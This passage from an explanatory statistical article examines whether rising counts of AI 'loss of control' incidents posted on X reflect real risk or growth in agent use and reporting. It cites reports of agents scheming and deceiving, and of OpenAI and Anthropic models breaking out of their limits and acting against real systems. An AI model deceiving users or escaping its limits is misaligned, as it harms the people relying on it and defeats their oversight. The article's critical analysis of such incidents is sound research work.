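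A constant false-positive rate would make the rise in incidents look smaller than it was, because the flagged posts grew more slowly than the incidents. If the scoring model wrongly accepted one flagged post in 1,000, it would add about 31 false incidents to the first period and 53 to the last, so the true rise would be from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold. False positives could create a false trend only if the error rate rose, for example because people learned to make more convincing screenshots.

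### Dividing out the control

The number of flagged posts grew from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise by 1.7 leaves growth of about 2.9-fold. General growth in talk on X about scheming therefore can't explain the whole rise, provided that this talk is a good control.

Dividing recorded incidents by the general volume of discussion could correct too much or too little for changes in reporting. More scheming gives people more to discuss, so the division may remove part of a real increase. But people's readiness to post evidence may also grow faster than the discussion. After a few screenshots of misbehaving agents have gone viral, programmers may start posting incidents they would previously have kept to themselves. That raises p, the probability that an incident is reported, much more than it raises the general volume of discussion.

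A closer control would be posts that include transcripts of the same products making ordinary mistakes. People who write these posts also have to use an agent, notice that something went wrong and share it, so comparing incident posts with them would also largely cancel out growth in use. The observatory could probably build this series from its existing data, since its scoring model already marks each post for ordinary errors and records whether it includes a transcript.

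The remaining factor of 2.9 still includes growth in the use of agents. Nobody has published how much people used agents in those months, but several new ones appeared. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework behind some of the study's most publicised cases, came out in November 2025, so it had few or no users during the first 32 days. Every OpenClaw incident in the last 32 days adds to the trend, even if OpenClaw was no more dangerous than the agents people used before. Leaving out incidents involving products released after October would show how much of the rise came from new products.

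Older figures give a rough idea of the growth in use. OpenAI's message volume grew 5.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, which at a steady pace means 1.8-fold growth over the four months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. Growth at that rate would leave a 1.6-fold increase unexplained out of the 2.9-fold total. But agents probably spread faster than chatbots did, and if their use tripled in those four months, that would explain the entire increase.

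### The count for July 2026

The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) described this as a sharp rise.

The near-doubling from June to July is too large to be chance, but June was a low month. July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, compared with 10.0 a day in the last 32 days of the original study, so there was no net increase over the roughly five months in between. If growth had continued at the study's 47% a month, July would have had about 2,000 incidents.

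Sina reports a record average of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, narrowly above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. If the March figure is also a 30-day average, the difference is about 23 incidents, which is less than one standard deviation of Poisson variation.

Reporting may also have changed in July. On 6 August, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) described several incidents from the preceding weeks in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of their limits and acted against real systems. Such stories could easily prompt people to post their own. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) notes the observatory's warning that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public.

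The severity of the incidents is some evidence that the trend isn't purely a change in reporting. Eastern Eye reports that most cases caused no significant harm, but the observatory classed a growing share as more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment. If users had just started posting more trivial cases, as happened with weak tornadoes, that share should have fallen.

The scores in the original study measure the strength of the evidence as well as the behaviour, so a complete transcript can score higher than a cropped screenshot of the same act. If the observatory still grades incidents this way, the share graded severe would rise as users learned to post fuller evidence, even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same. The study's separate score for harm would be a better basis for the comparison.

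Other databases can't show whether the trend is real. The AIID groups its 148 new incident numbers for May to July by the date its editors added them, as Atherton explains, so they don't show whether July was worse than June. The OECD's monitor counts the observatory's 300-odd incidents as a single incident, in an entry called *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

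### Keeping the same reporters

A count can also rise because more people are reporting. When companies join NHTSA's list, an analyst can correct for this by counting only reports from companies that were on the list for the whole period. The same method works for newspapers and contributors. The table shows an invented database.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from 20 contributors active in both years | 100 | 110 | +10% |
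| Records from contributors who joined in the second year | 0 | 70 | |
| All records | 100 | 180 | +80% |

Most of the 80% rise comes from new contributors. The remaining 10% could still reflect a change in reporting, because the original 20 contributors may have become more skilled or lost interest.

The fixed group's count can also understate a real rise. If a newcomer submits a story first, an established contributor may not submit it, so the group's count falls even though its members noticed just as many incidents. With newspapers, the analyst can avoid this by counting every incident the fixed group covered, regardless of who covered it first.

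For the AIID, a fixed group would be very small, since one person compiled half of the reports in the data behind the forecast to 2030. For the observatory, the group would be the X accounts that posted about AI every month. To protect privacy, the researchers remove usernames before they review posts, so they would have to replace each username with a code instead.

An analyst who follows the same companies over time still needs their mileage to account for changes in exposure, because a company may have ten times as many cars on the road at the end of the period as at the start.

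A fixed group doesn't help if its members search harder, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their own logs in 2026.

### Separate levels before and after a rule change

Some changes in reporting have a known date, such as NHTSA's higher crash-reporting threshold of June 2025. The analyst can then let the level jump on that date:

log(μ) = log(E) + a + b × t + c × after

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The jump is a factor of e^c, and b measures the trend within each period.

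Suppose a database gets 10 records a month for a year, then a new rule widens the reporting duty and it gets 15 a month the next year. If exposure is constant, a regression with no term for a jump at the rule change estimates growth of about 35% a year. Adding that term changes the estimate to no growth and a 50% increase on the date of the change.

Adding a term for the jump roughly doubles the standard error of the trend when the rule changes halfway through the series, because a jump in the middle looks much like a steady rise. The term also absorbs any real change in risk that happened at the same time, so finding no trend within either period does not show that risk stayed the same across the boundary.

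Known dates include those of changes in an organisation's methods as well as changes in the law. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used one model to score all five months of posts, so a switch of model can't explain their trend. If the observatory moves to a newer model, it should score a few months of old posts with both models and adjust for the difference.

### How much change would erase the trend

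These checks usually leave some doubt about how much reporting and use have changed. A tipping-point calculation shows how large those changes would have to be to account for the whole trend. It is often easier to judge whether the changes were that large than to estimate their actual size.

For the observatory's study, the risk per use is unchanged if

growth in use × growth in reporting = 2.9

where growth in reporting means growth beyond that of the flagged posts, which the control has already removed. The table shows the change in risk per use for different combinations.

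| Growth in the use of agents | No extra growth in reporting | Reporting up 1.5-fold | Reporting up 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If use doubled and people became 1.5 times as likely to post what they saw, the risk per use didn't rise. Both changes are plausible over four months when several new agents came out and some of their failures went viral.

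An even smaller change would make the result inconclusive. Allowing for the overdispersion that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, the 95% interval for the factor of 2.9 is about 2.0 to 4.1. If use and reporting together grew by a factor of 2.0, the lower end of the interval for the change in risk per use would be about 1.

We can turn this into a probability with the simulation method that Mengesha and colleagues used for chatbots and self-harm. They give each uncertain quantity a log-normal distribution with a central estimate and an uncertainty factor u, so that its 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by u to the estimate multiplied by u. If our central estimates are that use grew 1.8-fold (u = 1.5) and that reporting had no extra growth (u = 2), the probability that risk per use rose is about 85%. If the central estimate for growth in use is threefold instead, the probability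 drops to 46%. The conclusion depends mostly on how much use grew, and AI companies have that figure but haven't published it.

When use is growing, the policy response that Mengesha and colleagues recommend depends on the harm per use. If it is rising too, they class the harm as "escalating" and recommend an urgent response. If it is flat or falling, they class the harm as "mitigating" and recommend close monitoring. The observatory's data are consistent with both classifications.

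The case for a rise in the total number of incidents is stronger, because growth in use doesn't count against it. To explain the rise by itself, reporting would have had to grow 2.9-fold beyond the general growth in discussion, which is possible but a lot for four months. More of these incidents probably happened in early 2026 than in late 2025, mainly or entirely because more people were using agents.

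### Questions to ask about a claim that incidents are rising

The table applies the checks to the claim in The News International's headline, that loss-of-control incidents had "hit record high" in July 2026.

| Question | Answer for July 2026 |
|---|---|
| What did they count, and above what threshold? | Separate incidents that users posted about on X; most caused no significant harm |
| Was the starting point typical? | No, June had about half as many a day as February and March |
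| Is the change bigger than chance? | Yes from June to July; no for the new record against the March peak |
| Did exposure grow? | Almost certainly, but the reports give no figure for it |
| Did the reporters, the rules or the search effort change? | Several incidents at AI companies made news that month, which may have led more people to post |
| Did the most severe incidents rise too? | Their share reportedly grew, but the score may partly measure the quality of the evidence |
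| Did a control series rise as much? | The coverage mentions none for July |
| How much change in use and reporting would erase the rise? | A combined factor of 1.9 in one month |

Growth in use alone is unlikely to explain a 1.9-fold rise in a month. If use grew at the pace of OpenAI's messages in 2025, it rose by about 16%, and reporting would have had to rise by about 60% to explain the rest. A month of prominent news stories could perhaps have caused that, and the observatory could check by publishing July's number of flagged posts next to its number of incidents. Until then, the July figures are good evidence that recorded incidents recovered from a low month, but weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous than in March.
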